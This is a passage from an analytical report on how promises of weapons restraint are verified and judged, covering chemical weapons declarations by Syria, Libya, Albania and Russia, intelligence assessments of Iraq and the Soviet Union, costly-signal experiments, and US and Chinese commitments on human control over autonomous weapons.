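On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's military carried out the attack, which killed more than 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. The United States was preparing air strikes when it agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September.

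Syria's government handed over information in stages and submitted its formal declaration on 23 October. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals. According to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*, a specialist's analysis, this was a third more than outsiders had assumed, which made the declaration look honest. But some of the amounts were only estimates. Inspectors found discrepancies, and Syria had to send a revised list, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria submits more "detailed" list of chemical weapons*.

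Syria gave up everything it had declared. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and the OPCW later confirmed that other states had destroyed them. It also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. SIPRI writes that by 2016 the program was "thought to have been eliminated".

In April 2014, six months after Syria declared its chemical weapons, the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look into gaps in the declaration. Over the following years Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times, adding items such as a plant for making the poison ricin. Of the 26 issues the OPCW has recorded since 2014, it had resolved only seven by May 2026.

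Attacks provided other evidence. An OPCW team set up in 2018 to identify attackers has attributed six incidents to Syrian government forces and one to the Islamic State group. Its latest report, from January 2026, covered an October 2016 attack in which a helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on caves near Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

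The chemical used in an attack affects what the attack reveals about a declaration. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that any country may own, so dropping it breaks the ban on use but doesn't show that a government hid a stock. Sarin has almost no legitimate use. Syrian aircraft dropped it on Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly handed over all its chemical weapons, so the government must have kept some sarin or the means to make more.

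In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria ninety days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. The United States had already bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018 in response to chemical attacks. None of these penalties produced an accurate declaration.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than a hundred others may have had a role in the program. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) describes some of the rockets as the type used at Ghouta. Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria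 amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that the bombs matched those Syrian jets had dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun.

In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, reports that inspectors found more than 70 rockets and bombs. They also found hexamine, a stabilizer that had linked government forces to earlier attacks, and ingredients for sarin. Abdulghany calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. Russia, Assad's ally, told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

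Forgetfulness is a poor explanation for Syria's record, although an army fighting a civil war could lose track of some rockets in a remote depot. Inspectors asked Syrian officials about missing munitions for more than ten years, and the air force used sarin during that time. The new government has an interest in blaming Assad, but it had no control over the laboratory results or over the attack reports that the OPCW published before he fell.

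Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the Syrian authorities to keep them in place, but when the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders had been moved, reportedly to a scrapyard. Syria opened an investigation.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, AP reported. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). By September Syria had declared another production facility and two storage sites.

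### Libya and Albania

Muammar Gaddafi renounced chemical weapons in December 2003, and Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tons of mustard gas in bulk containers, a much larger amount of ingredients for chemical weapons, and more than 3,000 empty bombs, which workers crushed with bulldozers.

After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW about several hundred shells and a few bombs filled with mustard gas that his government had not declared. These munitions contained only a small fraction of the agent that Libya had already declared. But the omission was militarily important because they were ready to fire, while the declared gas was stored in bulk and the declared bombs were empty.

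Albania's case looks more like carelessness. In 2003, more than five years after joining the treaty, Albania itself told the OPCW about 16 tons of agent that officials said they had found in an old bunker. The communist government had acquired the agent decades earlier, and nobody has shown that later governments knew it was there.

### Russia

On 27 September 2017 Russia destroyed the last of the weapons it had declared, and OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction. The declared stock was made up of older agents such as mustard gas, sarin and a Russian version of the nerve agent VX. Russia has never publicly acknowledged making Novichok.

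Five months later Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed their finding and noted the agent's high purity. Both Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a perfume bottle containing the poison. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed the finding. Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings.

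Declarations are confidential, so outsiders can't check what Russia wrote about its Novichok laboratories. The poisonings took tiny amounts, and the CWC allows small quantities for protective research, so Russia could possess a little Novichok without necessarily hiding a stockpile. But the CWC doesn't permit using it to kill people. If Britain and Germany are right about who was responsible, Russia kept a chemical weapon after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of everything Russia declared, even if the declared figure of 40,000 tons was correct for the older agents.

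Navalny survived the 2020 poisoning but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded that epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog, had killed him. Chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when researchers hoped to turn it into a painkiller. The OPCW's then head, Fernando Arias, told its council that epibatidine was more toxic than VX and that the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers it when someone uses it to kill. Russia sent the OPCW several diplomatic notes in reply.

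RBC-Ukraine's *Putin may turn to chemical weapons if war hits a dead end* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Ukrainian military had counted more than 9,000 Russian uses of dangerous chemicals, 6,540 of them in the previous year. Most involved grenades filled with riot control agents such as CS, a tear gas that the CWC forbids as a method of warfare. Shephard Media's *US accuses Russia of using banned chemical weapons in Ukraine* reported that in May 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War.

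Ukraine's count comes from one side in a war, and Russia denies it. The OPCW has sent three technical missions to Ukraine, which confirmed CS in several battlefield samples but did not determine who had used it. Its mandate to name attackers covers only Syria. But a Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 that troops had dropped grenades containing a chemical agent, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Arias told the council that allegations were increasing on both sides.

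None of this shows that Russia's declaration of its stocks was false, because any country may own tear gas, and chloropicrin is also a soil fumigant. The declaration and the destruction of the stocks were reliable evidence that the old nerve gas was gone, but poor evidence of whether Russian forces would use other chemicals in the next war.

### How many declarations were incomplete

The share of the eight declared possessors that gave incomplete or late declarations depends mostly on whether Russia counts.

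| Cases counted | States | Share of the 8 states | Their share of all declared tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria and Libya | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Syria, Libya and Albania | 3 | 38% | 4% |
| Syria, Libya, Albania and Russia | 4 | 50% | 59% |

The last column gives the total stocks of the states concerned, not the amounts they left out, which nobody knows. Russia held the largest stocks. If its declaration was complete, the states that held the great majority of the world's chemical weapons described them accurately.

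A forecaster may care more about whether a state still had weapons after inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stock. Syria still had them, and so did Russia if the British and German accounts are right, which makes one or two states in eight. Libya is not counted because it disclosed its hidden shells before the process ended and destroyed them with the rest.

These shares leave out any state that had weapons and declared none. The United States has accused Iran and Myanmar of failing to declare past programs, which both deny. The count may also be too low, because the best-documented violators are again governments that collapsed. Only two of the eight fell to a rebellion after declaring their weapons, and both turned out to have hidden some. Dictators at risk of revolution may be more likely to cheat than other rulers, so this doesn't show that the other six hid anything.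 But nobody has been able to search Russia's archives as thoroughly as Syria's.

### The nuclear inspectors' record

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviewed how often inspections had missed serious violations of nuclear agreements. The IAEA's basic system had done well at checking the nuclear material that states declare. As far as is publicly known, no state had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from an inspected facility.

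The IAEA did not notice the secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built under its basic system. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. In North Korea, however, inspectors found in 1992 that the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Baker counts seven NPT members as having pursued a bomb, and inspectors' own measurements exposed only North Korea's program in time to matter. Other governments discovered the other six programs, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon.

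Baker finds no known major failure in the stronger systems that followed: the IAEA's additional protocol, the inspections under American and Soviet missile treaties, and the sensors that monitor for nuclear tests, which detected all six North Korean explosions. The record is encouraging but short. Iran is the only state known to have attempted much cheating under an additional protocol, and the one serious accusation under the missile treaties was the United States' claim that Russia had tested a banned missile. A system that caught only half of all violations would still have a one-in-four chance of catching the first two.

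The chemical record looks similar to the nuclear one, except that inspectors noticed the problem sooner. OPCW inspectors realized within months that Syria's declaration had gaps, whereas the IAEA had inspected Iraq for years without suspecting how much it was hiding. Syria had declared a weapons program, so the OPCW could ask detailed questions about whether its samples, production records and munitions were consistent. Iraq had declared only civilian nuclear work, so inspectors had no weapons history to check. But OPCW inspectors still didn't know where to look for what Syria had left out, and they found the rockets twelve years later with the help of a new government.

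The IAEA and the OPCW both depend on others to find secret sites. Baker concludes that the IAEA gets most of its leads from national intelligence agencies. Under an additional protocol, the IAEA can follow up a tip by requesting access itself. In most countries the OPCW cannot do this, and a member government has to make the accusation openly by requesting a challenge inspection. When allegations of chemical attacks emerged from Sudan's civil war, Arias told the council in March 2026 that the OPCW had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

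### What inspections add to a promise

Without inspections, outsiders can only believe or doubt a government's promise not to have chemical weapons. When inspectors check a declaration, they can compare its claims about factories, shells and tons of chemicals, so a government that leaves something out has to make the other claims consistent with the omission. Inconsistencies appeared in Syria's declaration almost immediately. The Soviet Union did not face this problem with its germ weapons, because nobody could ask it for production records.

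Inspections also remove weapons from governments that cheat. Assad's government kept some munitions and some ability to make sarin, but it gave up 1,300 tons of chemicals that it could have used over the next eleven years of war. It did so because it feared American air strikes. Inspectors made the deal workable, because the United States had no reason to accept Assad's word alone.

Inspections did not lead to a penalty large enough to stop Syria from cheating. The OPCW established that sarin and chlorine attacks had taken place and who was responsible, and Syria lost its vote in the organization, whose rules it was already breaking. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and in 2017 it ended the mandate of an earlier UN investigation. Iklé's question about what happens after detection is therefore as important for a treaty with inspectors as for one without.

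## How intelligence services and the public judge promises of restraint

A declaration of restraint is useful to other governments only if they can tell whether it is true. Where inspectors have no access, intelligence services make most of these judgments, and leaders and voters decide whether to believe the services. American intelligence services made both possible errors within about thirty-five years. They judged that the Soviet Union had little interest in germ weapons shortly before it expanded its program, and they dismissed Iraq's claim to have disarmed when the claim was true.

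### The CIA's estimate of 1969

In February 1969 the heads of the American intelligence agencies were due to approve a new estimate of Soviet chemical and biological weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency had asked for it on the Army's behalf, and it replaced a biological estimate from 1964, according to the CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* (1969).

Smithson writes that in 1969 the CIA thought Soviet officers were skeptical of germ weapons, because their effects were slow and unpredictable and the general population was vulnerable to them. The agency believed the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind and that Warsaw Pact commanders might get permission to use the weapons if they were being driven back. But it expected political considerations to "weigh very heavily against Soviet initiation" of biological warfare. The analysis informed Nixon's decision that November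 to renounce the weapons.

Smithson calls the CIA "far off the mark", which is a little harsh. Smithson contrasts its estimate with Soviet war plans to use smallpox and plague as strategic weapons, but the account of those plans comes largely from Alibek, who helped update them in 1989. The CIA had the mood of the Soviet generals about right, but its estimate failed as a forecast because that mood soon changed. Agencies that reviewed the subject every five years were unlikely to notice the change.

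The CIA may also have been right for the wrong reasons. It thought Soviet officers saw much the same drawbacks in germ weapons that the National Security Council staff listed that October as grounds for giving up American ones. Soviet generals seem to have cared more that they already had nuclear weapons. Analysts who know little about an adversary can easily assume it reasons as their own side does, and the CIA knew very little. In *Chemical Warfare Capabilities* (1970), its analysts admitted that they had "little direct evidence" on Soviet chemical weapons technology since the Second World War, and none that would support a confident estimate of stocks. Germ weapons are usually harder to detect than chemical ones.

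### Iraq's false denials

Smithson traces Iraq's interest in germ weapons partly to June 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraqi leaders believed that Israel had every kind of unconventional weapon, and they turned to germs as another way to deter it. Iraq restarted the program in 1983 and later disguised it as agricultural research. Its trade ministry bought 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, under the pretense that it was for health ministry facilities.

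After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its banned weapons, and Iraq replied that it had no biological weapons. The Pentagon had suspected that Iraq did, and had vaccinated about 150,000 troops against anthrax before the fighting. But it could not prove this, because the program looked like agricultural and medical work.

Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) exposed Iraq's lie about its biological weapons largely by checking quantities, much as the IAEA did with South Africa's uranium. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of growth medium a year, so Iraq's 39 tons would have lasted them nearly two centuries, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tons of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had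 run the program, defected to Jordan. Iraq then conceded that it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

Western analysts learned from Kamal's defection that Iraqi denials were worthless and that inspectors could search for four years without getting the whole story. But Kamal also told his UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders in 1991. American officials continued to cite his defection as proof of Iraqi deceit, and that part of his testimony became public only weeks before the 2003 invasion.

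### A true denial that few believed

In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages, saying it had no banned weapons. That was true on the main point. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and interrogated Saddam and his senior officials. Its final head, Charles Duelfer, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and had abandoned biological weapons work by about 1996.

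Duelfer also explained why Iraq had been so hard to believe. Saddam wanted the Security Council to lift its sanctions, so he had to convince it that the weapons were gone. But he also wanted Iran, which he considered his main enemy, to think that some might remain. Smithson quotes him telling officers as early as 1984 that threatening to bomb an enemy could achieve more than bombing him. In a speech in June 2000 he said that Iraq would not make do with a sword while others kept rifles, and foreign governments reasonably took this as a hint that it still had weapons.

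Saddam Hussein kept even his own commanders unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He didn't tell his senior generals until December 2002 that there were none for them to use. If the CIA had recruited one of those generals that summer, he would probably have given it a sincere but false report.

Iraq also had little evidence that it had disarmed. It had destroyed its banned weapons secretly in 1991, although the UN had told it to let inspectors supervise, and it had kept few records. When inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraqi officers searched their depots for traces of the old programs. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Military historians who later studied captured Iraqi files concluded that such orders were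 an attempt to comply, though they sounded like a cover-up to anyone listening in.

Saddam greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy, according to *The CIA misread Saddam*, a 2004 news report in The Vindicator. If he assumed that the US government already knew the weapons were gone, he would have seen little point in proving it, and may have taken the accusations as a bargaining position. He sent offers of better relations through diplomats and journalists, and a former CIA officer recalled that the Iraqis "really thought they could cut a deal".

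Much of this account comes from prisoners, who had reasons to distort it. Duelfer concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild his weapons programs once sanctions ended, although his team found no written plan. Iraq's claim about its stocks was true in 2002, but it might still have been a poor predictor of what Iraq would build in 2010.

### Why analysts discounted the contrary evidence

American agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear judgment. The Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that analysts had started by presuming that Iraq had active and growing programs, treated ambiguous purchases as confirmation, and based new assessments on old ones without carrying the doubts forward.

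After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the United States had no spy of its own reporting on the country's weapons. Its intelligence agencies relied heavily on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories.

Past mistakes had made the agencies more suspicious. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and Lord Butler's inquiry in Britain found that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced later assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thinks the agencies were already overestimating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons well before 2002, though they were broadly right about its nuclear and missile work. They may have assumed that production would keep growing whatever the inspectors did.

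The Senate committee found no analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure, but some of its Democratic members thought it had defined pressure too narrowly. The CIA commissioned its own review from a group led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director. According to PBS's *The Dark Side* (2006), two of the group's four reports were still secret at the time.

Analysts were right to give Iraq's denial no weight. Iraq had denied having biological weapons in 1991, when it had them, and again in 2002, when it did not, so the likelihood ratio of an Iraqi denial was about 1. But analysts were wrong to treat the inspections the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst was 90% sure in November 2002 that Iraq had hidden stocks, and thought inspectors had a 60% chance of finding some if they existed. By March the inspectors had made more than 700 visits and found little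 beyond some empty chemical warheads and missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range. The analyst should then have lowered the 90% to about 78%. But an analyst who assumes that Iraq can hide anything will expect inspectors to find nothing whether or not stocks exist, and will stay at 90% however many visits they make.

Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies much less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion. The drop to 78% fits that view. Inspectors did better than the agencies on the nuclear question, where there was more to measure. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived program.

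### What leaders and analysts look at

While the Iraq inquiries examined a single failure, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo looked for recurring habits of judgment across three cases, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Her *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

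Signaling theorists expect observers to respond to actions that require the other side to give something up, such as leaving a foreign war or joining a binding organization. Others expect them to watch for changes in armaments. Yarhi-Milo found mixed support for both ideas and better support for what she calls selective attention, in which people notice the signs that suit their beliefs, experience and jobs.

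Leaders put great weight on personal impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits, but the same Soviet concessions did not persuade his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had been more suspicious from the start. Carter's advisers also disagreed, with Zbigniew Brzezinski seeing Soviet moves in Africa as part of a drive to expand and Cyrus Vance seeing them as opportunism.

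Intelligence services have mostly inferred an adversary's intentions from its arsenal, because they collect data on it anyway and become expert in it over the years. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo contends that leaders often ignore these assessments in favor of what they learned in face-to-face meetings.

Her study does not establish whether the observers were right, because that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended at each point. It also concerns broad political aims rather than promises about a single weapon. Still, neither habit would work well for judging promises about germ weapons, as Gorbachev's denials and Biopreparat's medicine factories showed.

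### Experiments on costly signals

Archives cannot show whether an observer would have believed a signal if the sender had given up or risked more to send it. Experimenters can vary that sacrifice or risk and hold everything else constant. Most have tested threats, so their results apply to promises of restraint only by analogy.

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had people play bargaining games for money, some online and some in a laboratory with an MIT sample. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as costly-signaling theory predicts, but their opponents were as likely to back down without the payment as with it. After a free threat, 51% of the online players and 56% of the laboratory players backed down.

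The costs in those games were small. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested larger ones on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The four groups read about different kinds of cost:

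| When X pays | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with no refund | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Later, and only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| In installments, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| At once, with a refund if it keeps its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was no better than none at raising belief when X paid it at once, paid it in installments, or would pay it only for breaking its word. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may show a lack of resolve. A large cost raised belief by 0.85 points when X paid at once and by 0.46 when it would pay for breaking its word. The 0.35-point rise for installments could have been due to chance. Only the refundable cost raised belief whether it was small or large.

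The first column gives reason to be cautious about comparing the rows. All four groups in it read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so wording alone shifted belief more than most of the costs did.

If the result about refunds carries over to promises of restraint, the nearest equivalent might be paying to convert a weapons plant into a facility that is valuable only while it stays civilian. A government that resumed making weapons would lose that investment. The cancer laboratories at Fort Detrick were roughly this kind of investment.

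A more recent experiment tested whether foreigners understand that leaders can lose support at home for breaking their word. In October 2025 Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country that opposed an American military base. When its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, the share who thought the leader's own people approved was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader had made no threat. The drop was 27 points for a democracy and 30 for a dictatorship, a difference too small to be meaningful. The threat also made respondents more likely to expect an attack, by 22 points for the democracy and 24 for the dictatorship.

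These Americans evidently assumed that a dictator is punished as much for inconsistency as an elected leader is. That assumption is risky for secret weapons programs, because citizens can only punish a broken promise they know about. Soviet censors kept Biopreparat secret from the public.

One experiment, Bradley's *Real-effort and Communication* (2024), did use promises, and it made some take more effort to send than others. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not say that promises requiring more effort were more reliable, so they seem to have responded to the effort without believing it was informative. An insincere government could therefore gain trust through a visible effort that gave up nothing it needed.

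### Reassurance and prior beliefs

People also seem to need less evidence to believe in hostility than in goodwill. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, respondents judged a foreign country hostile when it mobilized a small part of its forces, but did not judge it conciliatory even when it withdrew a large part. Dismantling many weapons may therefore persuade fewer people of a government's restraint than a much smaller buildup would alarm.

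*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) used two survey experiments to study how the American public reacted to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, and costly concessions drove opinion further apart. These results contradict theorists' usual assumption that a signal's cost is a property of the signal and that everyone should therefore draw the same lesson from it.

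The same deal can reasonably narrow or widen a disagreement, depending on the likelihood ratio each person assigns to it. Suppose one voter thinks there is a 50% chance that Iran will refrain from building a bomb and another thinks 20%. If both accept that a government that will refrain is 9.5 times as likely to accept strict inspections as one that will build, as in the invented example of inspected treaties, they move to 90% and 70%, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 20. If the skeptic instead thinks a government planning to build would have signed just as readily to get sanctions lifted, the skeptic stays at 20% while the other voter still moves to 90%, and the gap grows to 70 points.

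A skeptic who refuses to change their mind may therefore be biased or may have a defensible theory of how cheats behave. Kertzer and colleagues interpret their results as motivated skepticism, in which people dismiss evidence that does not fit their worldview. Weinberger's supporters would have said that he had such a theory. An outsider can tell the two apart only by asking the skeptic beforehand what evidence would be convincing, then checking whether the answer changes once the evidence arrives.

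### From survey respondents to governments

Unlike intelligence analysts, survey respondents spend a few minutes on an imaginary country, have no colleagues to argue with and lose nothing if they are wrong. Nearly all the participants described here were American. But researchers who have put similar questions to political elites, including members of Israel's parliament, have mostly found that these elites respond much as the public does. Public opinion also matters in its own right when a legislature has to approve a treaty or lift sanctions.

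The experimental and archival evidence agrees most clearly on the influence of prior beliefs. Suspicious officials discounted Gorbachev's concessions, as suspicious respondents discounted Iran's, and the analysts of 2002 could explain away anything that did not fit their beliefs. The evidence agrees less on whether costly signals are more convincing. Quek's respondents believed them more than free ones, but the officials in Yarhi-Milo's documents often gave more attention to a conversation.

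Part of that difference may come from what the experimenters told their subjects. A participant who reads that Country X has paid a cost of 10 has no reason to doubt it. Real observers first have to establish that the other government paid any cost, which they could not do in Iraq's case.

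## Promises of human control over weapons and what armed forces are building

Governments that make promises about military AI mostly promise to keep a human involved. Few promise not to build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates them. A state can enlarge its arsenal without breaking a promise to keep a human involved, so such promises resemble China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first more than Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons.

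Governments word these promises differently. The Cove, an Australian Army professional-education site, quotes the British military's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" at UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, governments at such talks have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. Anyone using the promises as forecasts first has to determine what each one prohibits.

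### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense bill, cites the congressional analyst Kelley Sayler, who explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

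The directive does not ban any weapon either. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official when the revision came out, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon realistically and show that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for further instructions if it cannot. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it.

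Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are also exempt. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when there is an "urgent military need", though the Pentagon must now tell Congress within 30 days and give its reasons.

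Officials sometimes promise more than the directive requires. One told the news site NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Depending on what counts as critical, that could mean a human approves every strike or only the launch of an operation.

The United States has therefore promised to develop autonomous weapons carefully but has never promised to do without them. The directive gave no reason to expect that American forces would avoid them.

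### A rewrite in progress

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The order requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Commanders remain accountable for following the law. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the order, so the Pentagon could comply whether or not the updated directive keeps its central promise of human judgment.

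No revised directive seems to have become public by early December. Three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops and asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026).

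In a January strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it in February and March.

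A Pentagon spokesman said during the dispute that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the department would have given up little by accepting the company's terms on weapons, so its refusal is some evidence that it wanted to keep the option. The evidence is weak because any government might object to giving a supplier a veto over its weapons. NSPM-11 later made that objection official policy.

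The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules in June that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses.

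The committee's draft also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If the draft became law, a later defense secretary could not abandon the review by signing a new directive, but the law would still not limit how many autonomous weapons the United States builds.

### Budgets and a new command

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year the administration requested roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Congress may not grant the full request, and much of the money is for drones that people would still fly by remote control. But a government that expected to limit autonomy would be unlikely to request so much under the heading of autonomous warfare.

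Over the same period, the administration proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds. The Senate committee wants that office to confirm that autonomous weapons work as intended. Because the office is one of the few institutions that could show whether the Pentagon is keeping its promise to test weapons rigorously, the proposed cut is better evidence of how carefully the Pentagon will build them than the directive's wording is.

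Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, on the same level as those that run American operations in Europe and the Pacific. In April, Hegseth had told Congress to expect only a lower-ranking "sub-unified" command. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

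An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon plans to discuss the necessary legal powers with Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The Senate committee's draft supports a similar command, but the House version has no such language, according to Federal Budget IQ.

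The new command shows that the United States intends to build uncrewed weapons on a large scale, which nobody could have learned from the directive. This doesn't mean the Pentagon has relaxed human control, because the command would mostly organize purchases and training, and the armed forces could use it to field large numbers of remotely piloted drones.

### China's ban on use

China's declared position sounds stricter than the American one. In April 2018 its delegation to the UN talks in Geneva said it supported a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that the ban should not cover development. China could sign such a treaty and build the weapons without violating it, as long as it did not use them, a gap the Geneva Protocol also had.

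China also defined the weapons very narrowly. In a paper for the same talks, it listed five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions and the target.
- It learns by itself and develops abilities that people did not expect.

Few generals would want a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and cannot be recalled. A drone that hunts tanks by itself would fall outside the definition if its operator could switch it off. In 2022 China explicitly divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which attack indiscriminately and cannot be recalled, and "acceptable" ones, which people can suspend at any time.

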